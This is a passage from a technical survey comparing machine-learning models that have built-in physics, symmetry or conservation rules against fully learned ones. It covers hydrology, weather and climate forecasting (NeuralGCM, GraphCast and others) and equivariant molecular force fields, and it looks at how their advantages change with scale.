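The readable model also did worse than the LSTM on rivers whose measurements had been left out of training, scoring 0.614 against 0.692 in Australia and 0.674 against 0.719 in the US. In Britain it did no worse. It failed most in catchments where most of the rain leaves without reaching the gauge and this can't be predicted from the catchment traits. Because the model conserves water, it then has to send that water down the river. Averaging 32 runs with slightly altered traits closed most of the gap, but the result, like the sixteen copies of HBV, is harder to read than a single model.

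Equations help a river model extrapolate when they include the process that dominates under the new conditions. HBV treats stored water as a bucket that overflows faster as it fills, which is a reasonable description of an extreme flood. It has no equation for a riverbed that soaks up the last of the flow in a drought, and a flexible network can do better in that case.

A warmer climate will change several processes at once, including snowmelt, so dry years are only a partial stand-in for it. In snowy US catchments, Xia found that the simpler model's melt depended too strongly on air temperature. For each degree of spring warming, the timing of the predicted flow shifted more than that of the measured flow. Because the melt equation was readable, Xia could see that it used temperature alone and correct it in a single line, by adding a term that stands in for sunlight. Removing that term changed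 the median US score by only 0.0002, so two river models can have nearly the same average skill and still give different forecasts for a warmer spring.

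## Weather models with a physical core

Weather forecasters have only one atmosphere to learn from, whereas hydrologists can pool data from hundreds of rivers. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis combines past observations with a physics-based model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. Developers usually start their training data in 1979, when the satellite era began. At one snapshot every six hours, the years from 1979 to 2017 give about 57,000 snapshots, and more compute does not lengthen that record.

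If the short record is the main limit on accuracy, correct built-in physics should keep its advantage however much compute grows, because it reduces the error that comes from fitting a model to limited data. But even a short record contains many examples of ordinary weather, since each snapshot at 0.25° resolution covers about a million locations and the same physics applies at all of them. The record has few examples of the strongest storms and none of warmer climates.

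Researchers have begun to measure scaling curves for weather models. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) looks for the best combination of model size and data at each compute budget, as earlier studies did for language models. According to *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026), that work used standard transformers and scored only a single forecast step. It therefore gives no curve for a model with a physical core, so the evidence below comes from comparing finished models.

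### How NeuralGCM makes a forecast

Conventional forecasts come from general circulation models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of air motion on it. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers add hand-tuned approximations of their effects. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, kept the equations and replaced the approximations with a neural network. Their structured hybrid, NeuralGCM, changes the state of the atmosphere x at the rate

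dx/dt = D(x) + N_θ(x, s)

where D is the solver for the equations, N_θ is the network with weights θ, and s stands for outside influences such as sunlight and sea temperature.

A forecast starts with an encoder, which converts ERA5 data to the solver's vertical levels. The state then consists of the rotation and divergence of the wind, temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water and cloud ice. The solver calculates how large-scale motion changes these quantities under gravity and the Earth's rotation. The network processes one vertical column of air at a time, using the same weights for every column, and estimates the effects the solver leaves out, such as the heating from a cloud. NeuralGCM adds the rates of change from the solver and the network, moves the state forward in time and repeats the calculation. It updates the network's contribution about every 30 minutes of simulated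 time. A decoder converts the result into a forecast.

The network learns from errors in the finished forecast. As in the hybrid river model, automatic differentiation traces each error back through the equations, here through hundreds of steps. Kochkov and colleagues began training on six-hour forecasts and lengthened them to as much as five days. In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately before inserting it into the solver, and the combination often became unstable or drifted towards an unrealistic climate.

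### Skill and cost

Kochkov and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with other models on 732 forecasts from 2020, a year none of the learned models were trained on. Over the first one to three days, NeuralGCM and GraphCast, a fully learned model from Google DeepMind, had the lowest errors. NeuralGCM's ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on almost all variables, heights and lead times (how far ahead a forecast extends).

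This comparison does not isolate the effect of the physical core, because NeuralGCM's grid cells were almost three times as wide as GraphCast's and the two models had different loss functions. A better-matched test used versions of both models trained on data through 2017. In forecasts for years up to 2022, GraphCast's errors grew with distance from the training years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

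NeuralGCM needs little compute. With a 1.4° grid, it simulated 70,000 days in 24 hours on one specialised AI chip, whereas X-SHiELD, a very detailed conventional model, simulated 19 days in the same time on 13,824 processor cores. Most of the saving comes from NeuralGCM's much coarser grid. Fully learned models are also tens of thousands of times faster than conventional ones, so saving compute is not a reason to keep the physical equations.

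Newer learned ensembles are much more accurate than conventional forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares temperature forecasts over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had an error score 25% lower than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen, an operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, had one 17% lower. A standard statistical correction lowered the ECMWF ensemble's own score by 14%. The comparison did not include NeuralGCM, so these figures don't rank it against the newer models.

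Forty years of data have been enough for neural networks without a physical core to overtake physics-based models in average forecast skill. These networks still depend on physics indirectly, because ECMWF's physics-based system helped produce both the reanalysis they are trained on and the starting conditions for most of their forecasts.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Averages contain few extremes, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested extremes separately in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first posted in 2025). They used the highest and lowest ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017 as the records for each calendar month at every land location outside Antarctica. Counting each location and time separately, heat broke these records 162,751 times in 2020, cold 32,991 times and wind 53,345 times.

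The learned models GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on most temperature forecasts overall. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was more accurate than all the learned models at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have trouble extrapolating.

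Part of the gap comes from what each forecast represents. Suppose London has an even chance of reaching 34 °C or 40 °C, and the record is 38 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the mean, 37 °C, which is below the record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast a record about half the time. If researchers score only the days when a record was broken, they don't count HRES's false alarms.

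*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of error for 2022. The table shows the results for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
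| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

On a score that also counts false alarms, HRES did worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which would be a poor weighting for heat warnings. Biegert and colleagues separated the causes and found that the forecasts contained roughly the same information about coming records. The models differed mainly in how often they predicted one.

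Ensembles avoid much of this problem because they can assign a probability to a record. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, but Wessel and colleagues found the opposite for heat. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse than both learned ones on a proper score for predicting records. The study did not cover cold or wind.

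These tests are also easier than the word "record" suggests, because record-breaking weather may still resemble a model's training data. Some models in the 2022 comparisons had trained on data from after 2017, and a temperature that is unprecedented in London in July may be common in Madrid.

### Cyclones withheld from training

Removing a type of event from the training data is a stricter test. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a fully learned model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They dropped every snapshot in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 to 5. A control version lost a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained five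 copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

The control predicted the storms' growth fairly well, about as well as the version trained on all the data. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data when the forecast began, it predicted the storm would weaken. Yet this version forecast ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones about as well as the others, so an average score would not have revealed the failure.

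FourCastNet could apply what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model could still predict many intense storms in that region. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as with the full data. Training on storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressure often falls just as low. Temperature contrasts drive those storms, while tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour.

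The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is a real example of transfer. The area around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own learned model, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while FuXi stayed below 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data that were as strong or stronger, and reports no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately.

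Would a physical core help with a cyclone stronger than any in training? Above the lowest layer of air, the wind speed V at distance r from a cyclone's centre approximately satisfies

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward pressure force balances the two outward forces on the right. In FourCastNet's forecasts, this balance failed within about 200 km of the centre, even with the full training data. NeuralGCM's solver includes these forces, which should help. But the heat from condensation would come from NeuralGCM's network, which would have to extrapolate too. Sun and colleagues didn't test a hybrid, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. The river models had a similar weakness, since their equations helped with rare floods but not with droughts that depended on a missing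 process.

Learned models without a physical core have since improved at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. The peak winds it predicted were still too weak, perhaps partly because its training data, ERA5, also underestimates them. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. On average, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later.

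### Decades of climate, and conservation rules

Climate simulations run for decades, so small errors can build up. Kochkov and colleagues gave NeuralGCM the observed sea temperatures and started 37 simulations of 40 years each, and 22 finished without becoming unstable. Those 22 reproduced the observed warming and had smaller regional temperature errors than 22 conventional models. When the researchers made the sea 4 °C warmer, however, NeuralGCM drifted and its response no longer looked plausible. The equations did not prevent this, probably because the network had learned how clouds and radiation behave only in the present climate.

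A conservation rule is a much smaller piece of physics than a solver. One later version of NeuralGCM keeps global average surface pressure fixed, which in effect fixes the total mass of the air. In *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025), all 37 runs of this version stayed stable from 1980 to 2023.

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a conservation rule but no solver. A network predicts the next state of the atmosphere, and a correction then keeps the total mass of dry air constant and balances the global water budget. This hard constraint controls the totals but not where the air and water are or how warm they are.

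*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared ACE2.1 with seven other models, including two versions of NeuralGCM. The groups trained their models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 (slightly different years for DLESyM) and ran them through 2024 with observed sea temperatures. The training data were therefore nearly the same, but each group chose its own architecture, model size and tuning. Most of the models matched the ERA5 climate more closely than a conventional model did, although that model had not been fitted to ERA5. The table shows how the models handled recent warming and an artificially warmer sea.

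| Model | Built-in physics | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land temperature with a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Solver for air motion | Closer to ERA5 | Rises more than over the sea, as expected |
| DLESyM | None | Closer to ERA5 | Rises more than over the sea, as expected |
| ArchesWeather, two versions | None | Closer to ERA5 | Rises, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1 | Conservation rule | Less accurate | Falls, which is implausible |
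| cBottle and MD-1.5 | None | Less accurate | Falls, which is implausible |

The amount of built-in physics does not explain this ranking. DLESyM has no solver but responded much like NeuralGCM, while ACE2.1 cooled the land even though it conserved mass. NeuralGCM's response was also more plausible than in 2023, so details other than the solver matter. DLESyM fills in missing data by extending sea temperatures across the land, and the experiment raised those values too, which may have helped it somewhat. Henn and colleagues doubt that such choices explain all the differences.

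The short record also led the organisers to exclude carbon dioxide as an input. It rose so steadily that a network could have used it to identify the date and memorise when each El Niño happened. An earlier version of ACE2 that used carbon dioxide reproduced the warming trend that ACE2.1 missed, but a correlation in the historical record is weak support for predictions about a future that differs from it.

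Changes to training can also help. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that hiding some variables during training, together with removing the global mean, made a later ACE model generalise better to unfamiliar climates. Developers can also supplement the fixed weather record with simulations of warmer climates or stronger storms. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for record-breaking weather, although the networks would also learn the simulator's mistakes.

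### What a forecaster can read

In a fully learned model such as GraphCast, a forecaster can read the predicted wind, temperature and pressure at each step but cannot see how the network computed them from the previous step. ACE2's conservation rule adds a guarantee about global totals but leaves the rest of the calculation opaque.

NeuralGCM lets a forecaster split each change in the weather into a part from the physics solver and a part from the neural network. If the air over Spain becomes drier, the solver's output shows how much moisture the wind carried away, and the network's output shows how much the local column of air lost or gained. The forecaster still can't see why the network produced its figure. In the 2023 version, that figure also combined rain and evaporation. The version that Henn and colleagues tested predicts evaporation separately and calculates rain from the water budget,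 so a forecaster can read both.

The conventional model is more transparent in principle, since people wrote all of its equations. But one American atmospheric model has 376,578 lines of code, more than most forecasters could read, while GraphCast has 5,417. NeuralGCM lacks the conventional model's readable equations for clouds and radiation, but its program is much simpler.

The solver's part may not stay meaningful, because the network adds its output to the same quantities that the solver changes. It can therefore correct the solver's errors as well as represent clouds. The network works on one column at a time, which limits its ability to move air sideways, but Kochkov and colleagues also gave it the horizontal gradients of each quantity because this improved the forecasts. These gradients contain some of the information needed to estimate transport, so the network could learn to undo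 part of the solver's work.

The evidence so far suggests that the solver still does much of what it was designed to do. NeuralGCM kept a realistic balance between wind and pressure outside the tropics, while GraphCast's error in this balance grew during the forecast. NeuralGCM's estimates of rain minus evaporation were close to ERA5 on average but too low for tropical extremes. However, a forecast can have realistic winds even if the network is correcting the solver's errors. A stronger test, like the one with the absurd river model, would be to give NeuralGCM a deliberately wrong solver, retrain the network, and measure how much forecast skill returns.

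## Built-in symmetry and measured scaling laws

Researchers have measured how the effect of imposed structure changes with scale most carefully for symmetry. They have trained networks with and without a built-in symmetry on growing budgets and fitted scaling laws to both, which the river and weather studies did not do. These results test Sutton's advice not to build in symmetries. A symmetry gives a network structure but does not make it readable, so the results bear on transparency only indirectly, by showing whether an exactly true constraint stays useful as compute grows.

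### Two ways to handle rotation

Most of the evidence comes from force fields, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists use them to simulate how molecules move, because the quantum-mechanical calculations that supply the training data are too slow for long simulations.

In an equivariant force field, the predicted forces rotate with the molecule. If a water molecule rotates 90 degrees around the z-axis, for example, a force of (2, 0, 0) on one of its atoms becomes (0, 2, 0), while the energy stays the same. One way to guarantee this is to let each layer only add vectors and multiply them by numbers that don't depend on orientation, such as functions of the distances between atoms. Since R(a·v + b·w) = a·Rv + b·Rw for any rotation R, rotating the vectors v and w rotates the result in the same way. Ordinary layers break this rule. Many of them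 set negative values to zero, for example, and which coordinates are negative depends on the molecule's orientation.

The alternative method is data augmentation. Each time a molecule comes up in training, the program randomly rotates it and the correct forces together. A plain network can then learn from examples that orientation doesn't matter, though only approximately.

How many rotated copies would it need? Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, give a rough estimate. They assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that atoms up to 4 Å away matter. The farthest atom can lie anywhere on a sphere with a radius of 4 Å, so covering the sphere at this resolution takes about

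4π·4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000

rotations. That is feasible, especially because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

Other symmetries are much harder to learn this way. The order in which a file lists the atoms shouldn't affect the energy either, but 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in 30!, or about 3 × 10³², different orders. Covering every position a molecule could occupy in unlimited space would take infinitely many copies. Nearly all modern force fields therefore build in both symmetries, including most that their developers call unconstrained, and the dispute is mainly about rotation.

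### Colliding objects and a constant advantage

Brehmer and colleagues studied simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts where they will be at a third. One network was a standard transformer. The other was an equivariant transformer of similar design, with some of its channels holding geometric objects such as points, directions and rotations. With budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and practically unlimited data, the fitted curves were

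plain: L = 1.03·C^(−0.268)

equivariant: L = 0.14·C^(−0.236)

The 95% intervals for the two exponents, 0.213–0.284 and 0.212–0.267, overlap almost completely, so the experiment gives no evidence that symmetry changes the exponent. However, the equivariant network had about half the loss at every budget.

The central estimates imply a slowly shrinking advantage, but their intervals are so wide that the shrinkage could easily be noise. The plain network's loss is 2.3 times the other network's at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.8 times at 10¹⁹, and its compute multiplier falls from about 21 to 9. If the central estimates were exact, the curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, around a hundred times the compute budget of a large language model.

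The equivariant network also used the hardware less efficiently, and a tenfold slowdown, the largest difference mentioned earlier, would cancel out a ninefold multiplier. An engineer with a fixed number of chip hours might therefore have done as well with the plain transformer, though better software could change that.

Brehmer and colleagues then fixed compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network's lead was much larger on small datasets, where the networks trained on each scene many thousands of times. Augmenting the data with random rotations removed this extra lead and made a plain transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant network. When every scene was new, augmentation made no difference, because rotating a scene that is used only once adds no information. The equivariant network kept its compute advantage in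 that case. Augmentation can therefore replace a built-in symmetry when data are scarce and compute is plentiful, which is nearly the reverse of the usual claim that structure matters only when data are scarce.

Both networks had human knowledge built in. They moved each object as a rigid whole, a hard constraint that substantially improved accuracy in early tests, and they did not depend on the order of the surface pieces. The experiment measures the value of adding one more true constraint to these.

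### Molecules and a widening gap

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a much larger effect in force fields. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a large public collection of quantum-mechanical calculations. All four use message passing, in which the network repeatedly updates each atom's internal state with information from nearby atoms, but they handle geometry differently. The losses below are calculated from the fitted curves at two budgets within the experiments' range.

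| Network | How it represents geometry | Exponent | Loss at 10¹⁶ operations | Loss at 10¹⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Raw positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | Arrows and more detailed angular patterns | 0.403 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

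The plain network's loss is 2.4 times eSEN's at the smaller budget and 4.4 times at the larger one. To match eSEN, it would need about 490 times the compute at the smaller budget and 33,000 times at the larger, though both figures are extrapolations well beyond the largest plain network in the study. Rotational symmetry removes only three dimensions, which is too few to explain such different exponents.

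Symmetry alone can't explain it either. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotational symmetry exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. They differ in how much geometric detail they can represent. A network that receives only distances between pairs of atoms has to compute the angles over several layers, while eSEN can represent fine angular detail directly. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that eSEN's own exponent improved when they allowed more detailed angular patterns without changing the symmetry. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from representing geometry in more detail, and less of it from ruling out predictions that violate the symmetry.

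The ranking of the slopes held when compute was measured in hours on identical chips, which addresses the main weakness of the rigid-body study. A large difference in exponents also remained on a more varied set of four million molecules, including metal complexes and fragments of biomolecules.

The plain baseline is the weakest point. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh first tried an ordinary transformer that took in atomic coordinates directly, but its loss stopped improving early in training, so they used a plain message-passing network instead. That network got worse with more layers, so they kept it at five and widened it as the compute budget grew. Its exponent of 0.142 may be due as much to this design as to the absence of symmetry.

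### Symmetry as a penalty

In the same study, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested symmetry as a soft constraint. They rotated each molecule at random five times and added the errors on the rotated copies to the plain network's loss. The penalty left the compute exponent at about 0.14. Each training step required six evaluations instead of one, so the network needed about six times as much compute to reach the same loss. At equal compute, its loss was higher by a factor of 6^0.14, or about 1.3.

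With the penalty, loss fell slightly faster as data grew, because each molecule provided more information about rotation, but more slowly as the network grew, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. This kind of penalty is a form of augmentation with several copies per step, and as in the rigid-body study, augmentation adds little when new molecules are plentiful.

Augmentation did help when the training data was repeated. With only 1% of the molecules, repeated a hundred times, the plain network began to overfit, and its loss stopped following a power law. With random rotations, its loss again followed almost exactly the same curve as on fresh data. But eSEN also kept its usual curve under these conditions, so the gap between the two networks kept widening. Brehmer and colleagues had found that augmentation closed the gap caused by scarce data, but here it prevented overfitting without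 improving the plain network's exponent.

Averaging the trained network's predictions over many rotations makes it nearly equivariant without further training, but this hardly helped. The gain levelled off at about 32 rotations and did not change how fast the loss fell as the network grew. This fits the view that inconsistency between orientations was not the plain network's main handicap.

Testing one penalty does not show how others would perform. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried another, based on very small rotations, but could not get stable training with it. Still, the contrast resembles the one in the asteroid study, where the equation built into the architecture remained useful but the added penalty was not worth the extra computation.

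### An ordinary transformer on the same molecules

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) got an ordinary transformer to work where Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had not. They took the architecture of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and removed the part that encodes word order. The model has no built-in rotational symmetry. It receives each molecule as a sequence of chemical elements and coordinates, without a list of which atoms are neighbours.

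In the first of two training stages, the network learned to predict the next item in sequences that contained the atoms, their positions, the energy and the forces, with the continuous values sorted into bins. In the second, it learned to output the energy and forces as continuous numbers. The researchers rotated the molecules at random in both stages. Training was sometimes unstable, and when it failed they halved the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and resumed.

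One comparison was between a small eSEN model and a transformer with one billion parameters. Both were trained on the same four million OMol25 molecules, with roughly the same number of operations.

| | eSEN, small | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training operations | about 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Average energy error (meV) | 129.8 | 118.0 |
| Average force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
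| Time to process 100 atoms | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error was 41% higher. Kreiman and colleagues call the two models comparable, which is generous to the transformer because simulations use the forces to move atoms. The transformer was faster despite having more than 150 times as many parameters, because current chips and software suit its large, regular multiplications better than eSEN's many small ones.

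When a molecule was rotated, the transformer's predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two forces point the same way, was above 0.99. The transformer had learned most of the symmetry from examples.

The network had also learned that nearby atoms usually matter more. In its first nine layers, attention, the weight that one atom's calculation gives to another, fell steeply with distance. In later layers, attention reached farther for atoms that were more isolated. Kreiman and colleagues found these patterns only by analysing the trained network, so they are post-hoc explanations. In a conventional force field, a person chooses the distance beyond which atoms don't exchange messages directly, so anyone can look it up. This makes the conventional force field easier to interpret on this one point, even though the rest of its network is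 opaque.

The paper also reports that the transformer's first-stage loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, falling without levelling off up to about a billion. But there is no matching curve for eSEN, and a single comparison near 10²⁰ operations can't show whether the gap in force error would grow or shrink.

### Larger force fields in 2026

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, tested more directly whether built-in geometry loses its value with scale. (MLIP stands for machine-learned interatomic potential, another name for these force fields.) Their model, AllScAIP, has no built-in rotational symmetry. It first combines information from each atom's neighbours and then lets every atom exchange information with every other. Two optional features give it angles and distances in a convenient form. The researchers trained it with and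 without these features at two sizes, on 4 million and on 102 million molecules. The table shows how much leaving out both features changed the errors.

| Parameters | Training molecules | Change in energy error | Change in force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +20% | +9% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +15% | +9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 85 million | 102 million | −4% | +3% |

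For the larger model with more data, the features made energy predictions slightly worse and force predictions only a few percent better. Leaving them out also made the model about three and a half times faster, so most users would probably drop them at that scale. Qu and colleagues conclude that researchers should scale first and add such knowledge second. The table supports this conclusion for the larger model. But removing the features raised the smaller model's force error by 9% on either dataset, so more data alone did not make them redundant.

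These features aren't a symmetry constraint, and the model without them still has many built-in assumptions, including translation symmetry, the irrelevance of atom order and the use of neighbourhoods. A comparison with eSEN is more informative about rotation. The next table compares the 85-million-parameter AllScAIP, without the optional features, to a medium-sized eSEN. Energy errors are per atom.

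| Training molecules | Energy error, AllScAIP | Energy error, eSEN | Force error, AllScAIP | Force error, eSEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1.25 | 1.32 | 7.55 | 6.78 |
| 102 million | 0.64 | 0.84 | 5.23 | 4.76 |

AllScAIP extended its lead on energies when the dataset had about 25 times as many molecules. eSEN stayed ahead on forces, where AllScAIP's error was 11% higher on the small dataset and 10% higher on the large one. This relative gap looks nearly constant, but two points can't establish a trend, and the models did not have matched compute.

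The energy result probably has little to do with rotation. eSEN passes messages only between atoms within a fixed distance, but electric forces reach farther. In a test that compressed and stretched groups of molecules, eSEN's error was about 110 meV and AllScAIP's about 10 meV. When Qu and colleagues removed the step that connects all atoms, AllScAIP's energy error on the large dataset rose from 0.64 to 0.96 and its force error from 5.23 to 6.15. With both models limited to local connections, the equivariant eSEN was more accurate on both measures. Unlike rotational symmetry, which is exact, the distance cutoff is an approximation, and it seems to have held eSEN back, as Sutton's history would lead us to expect of approximate rules.

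Bigi and colleagues report the strongest results for a model without built-in rotational symmetry, called PET, whose largest version has 730 million parameters. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for predicting which proposed crystals are stable, PET scored 0.924 against eSEN's 0.925 on the main measure, which combines missed crystals and false alarms. PET was clearly better on a test of atomic vibrations. On SPICE, a collection of smaller molecules, a version with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. Bigi and colleagues made three times as many passes through the data as eSEN's developers, but estimate that the total compute was similar because each pass required less.

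A model that learns symmetry from data can still break it in ways that an average error doesn't show. Titanium can form a cubic crystal that is unstable at low temperature, but the forces on its atoms cancel out. An equivariant model keeps the crystal in this arrangement. PET's tiny directional errors pushed the atoms out of it, and the crystal collapsed into a different structure. This may help someone looking for stable crystals, but it would cause errors in software that relies on the original symmetry. Among 256,963 relaxed crystals, PET kept the starting symmetry in 70% by a strict criterion and in 88% by a looser one. Users can correct the forces to restore a known symmetry, which imposes the constraint after training.

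Conservation of energy has proved harder to leave out. A force field conserves energy if it computes each force as the slope of a single energy function. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster, but Bigi and colleagues found that models that do this often perform worse in practical calculations, even when their test errors are as low as those of energy-conserving models. They recommend training without the constraint first and adding it for a final stage, which keeps most of the speed of unconstrained training and produces a model that conserves energy.

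### AlphaFold 3

The best-known case of a developer dropping a built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 2 used an equivariant module to position the parts of a protein in space, whereas AlphaFold 3 uses a plain network and data augmentation. According to Brehmer and colleagues, AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariance, and neither did the developers of a 2023 model that predicts the shapes of small molecules.

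AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading scientific model can do without built-in rotational symmetry. It doesn't show how the benefit of that symmetry changes with scale, because its developers changed much else at the same time and didn't publish scaling curves for versions with and without it. Symmetry also matters less for predicting protein structures than for predicting forces. A protein structure is equally correct in any orientation, so rotating the whole structure slightly introduces no error, whereas a force that points slightly the wrong way is an error that a simulation repeats at every step.

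### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline probably explains most of the disagreement. If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves continued to 10²⁰ operations, the plain network's loss would be about 27 times eSEN's. At roughly that budget, Kreiman and colleagues measured a transformer's force error at only 1.4 times eSEN's, and its energy error was lower. The two studies define their losses differently, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between these results. A scaling law for a plain message-passing network evidently does not describe a well-trained transformer, and the transformer that failed in the earlier study may just have needed a better training method.

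The equivariant side of the later comparison may have been weak too. A model with six million parameters is probably too small to make good use of 10²⁰ operations, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and data should grow together. The medium-sized eSEN reached a force error of 6.8 on the same four million molecules, about half that of the small one and little more than a third of the transformer's. The medium model presumably used more compute, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it suggests that equivariant models can do better than the small eSEN.

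The studies also cover different ranges of compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest runs used roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the rigid-body study went up to 10¹⁹. Curves that are steep at this scale may flatten with more compute, and both studies used far less than current language models are trained with.

The task matters as well. Free fall is easy to describe with a few geometric quantities, which could explain why the equivariant transformer did well with few parameters. But further progress on that task depends on detecting collisions precisely. Brehmer and colleagues suspect that this takes about as much general-purpose computation in either network, which would produce an offset. In every molecule, by contrast, the force on an atom depends on the fine arrangement of its neighbours, so a richer description of angles may keep helping as the loss falls.

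Equivariant layers run slowly on current chips, which favours plain transformers in practice even when operation counts favour symmetry. But eSEN's curve was still steeper when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh counted hours instead of operations, so this slowness does not always cancel the benefit of symmetry.

Large networks can learn rotational symmetry very accurately from data. AllScAIP's cosine similarity was 0.68 with random weights and 0.9999 after training, the same as an equivariant model's. A force field can therefore be competitive without built-in rotational symmetry. There is also no sign that building it in limits how low the error can go. In the rigid-body study and in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's, the equivariant networks had lower losses than the plain ones throughout the range, and eSEN was still more accurate than AllScAIP on forces with 102 million molecules. Developers who drop the symmetry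 mostly gain speed and simpler software, and these advantages depend on today's chips.

It is still unclear whether symmetry improves the scaling exponent. Testing this would require scaling curves for a well-tuned transformer and a high-order equivariant network on the same molecules, measured in both operations and hours, and none of these studies makes that comparison. So far, the evidence contradicts the strong form of Sutton's third premise, that built-in knowledge always eventually obstructs progress, but it also shows that a general method can learn to approximate a true constraint.

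## Symbolic programs, solvers and proof checkers

A built-in symmetry can make a network more accurate, but it doesn't give people anything to read. Symbolic programs are readable because each step is a named operation with fixed rules that anyone can carry out by hand. A neuro-symbolic system combines such symbols with a learned network, and how much of it a person can read depends on what the symbols are used for. They can form a program that computes every answer, a tool that the network may call (such as an equation solver), or a checker that accepts or rejects the finished output. Because a checker doesn't help produce the answer, removing it would leave every output unchanged, but people would no longer know which outputs to trust.

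### Turning a question into a program

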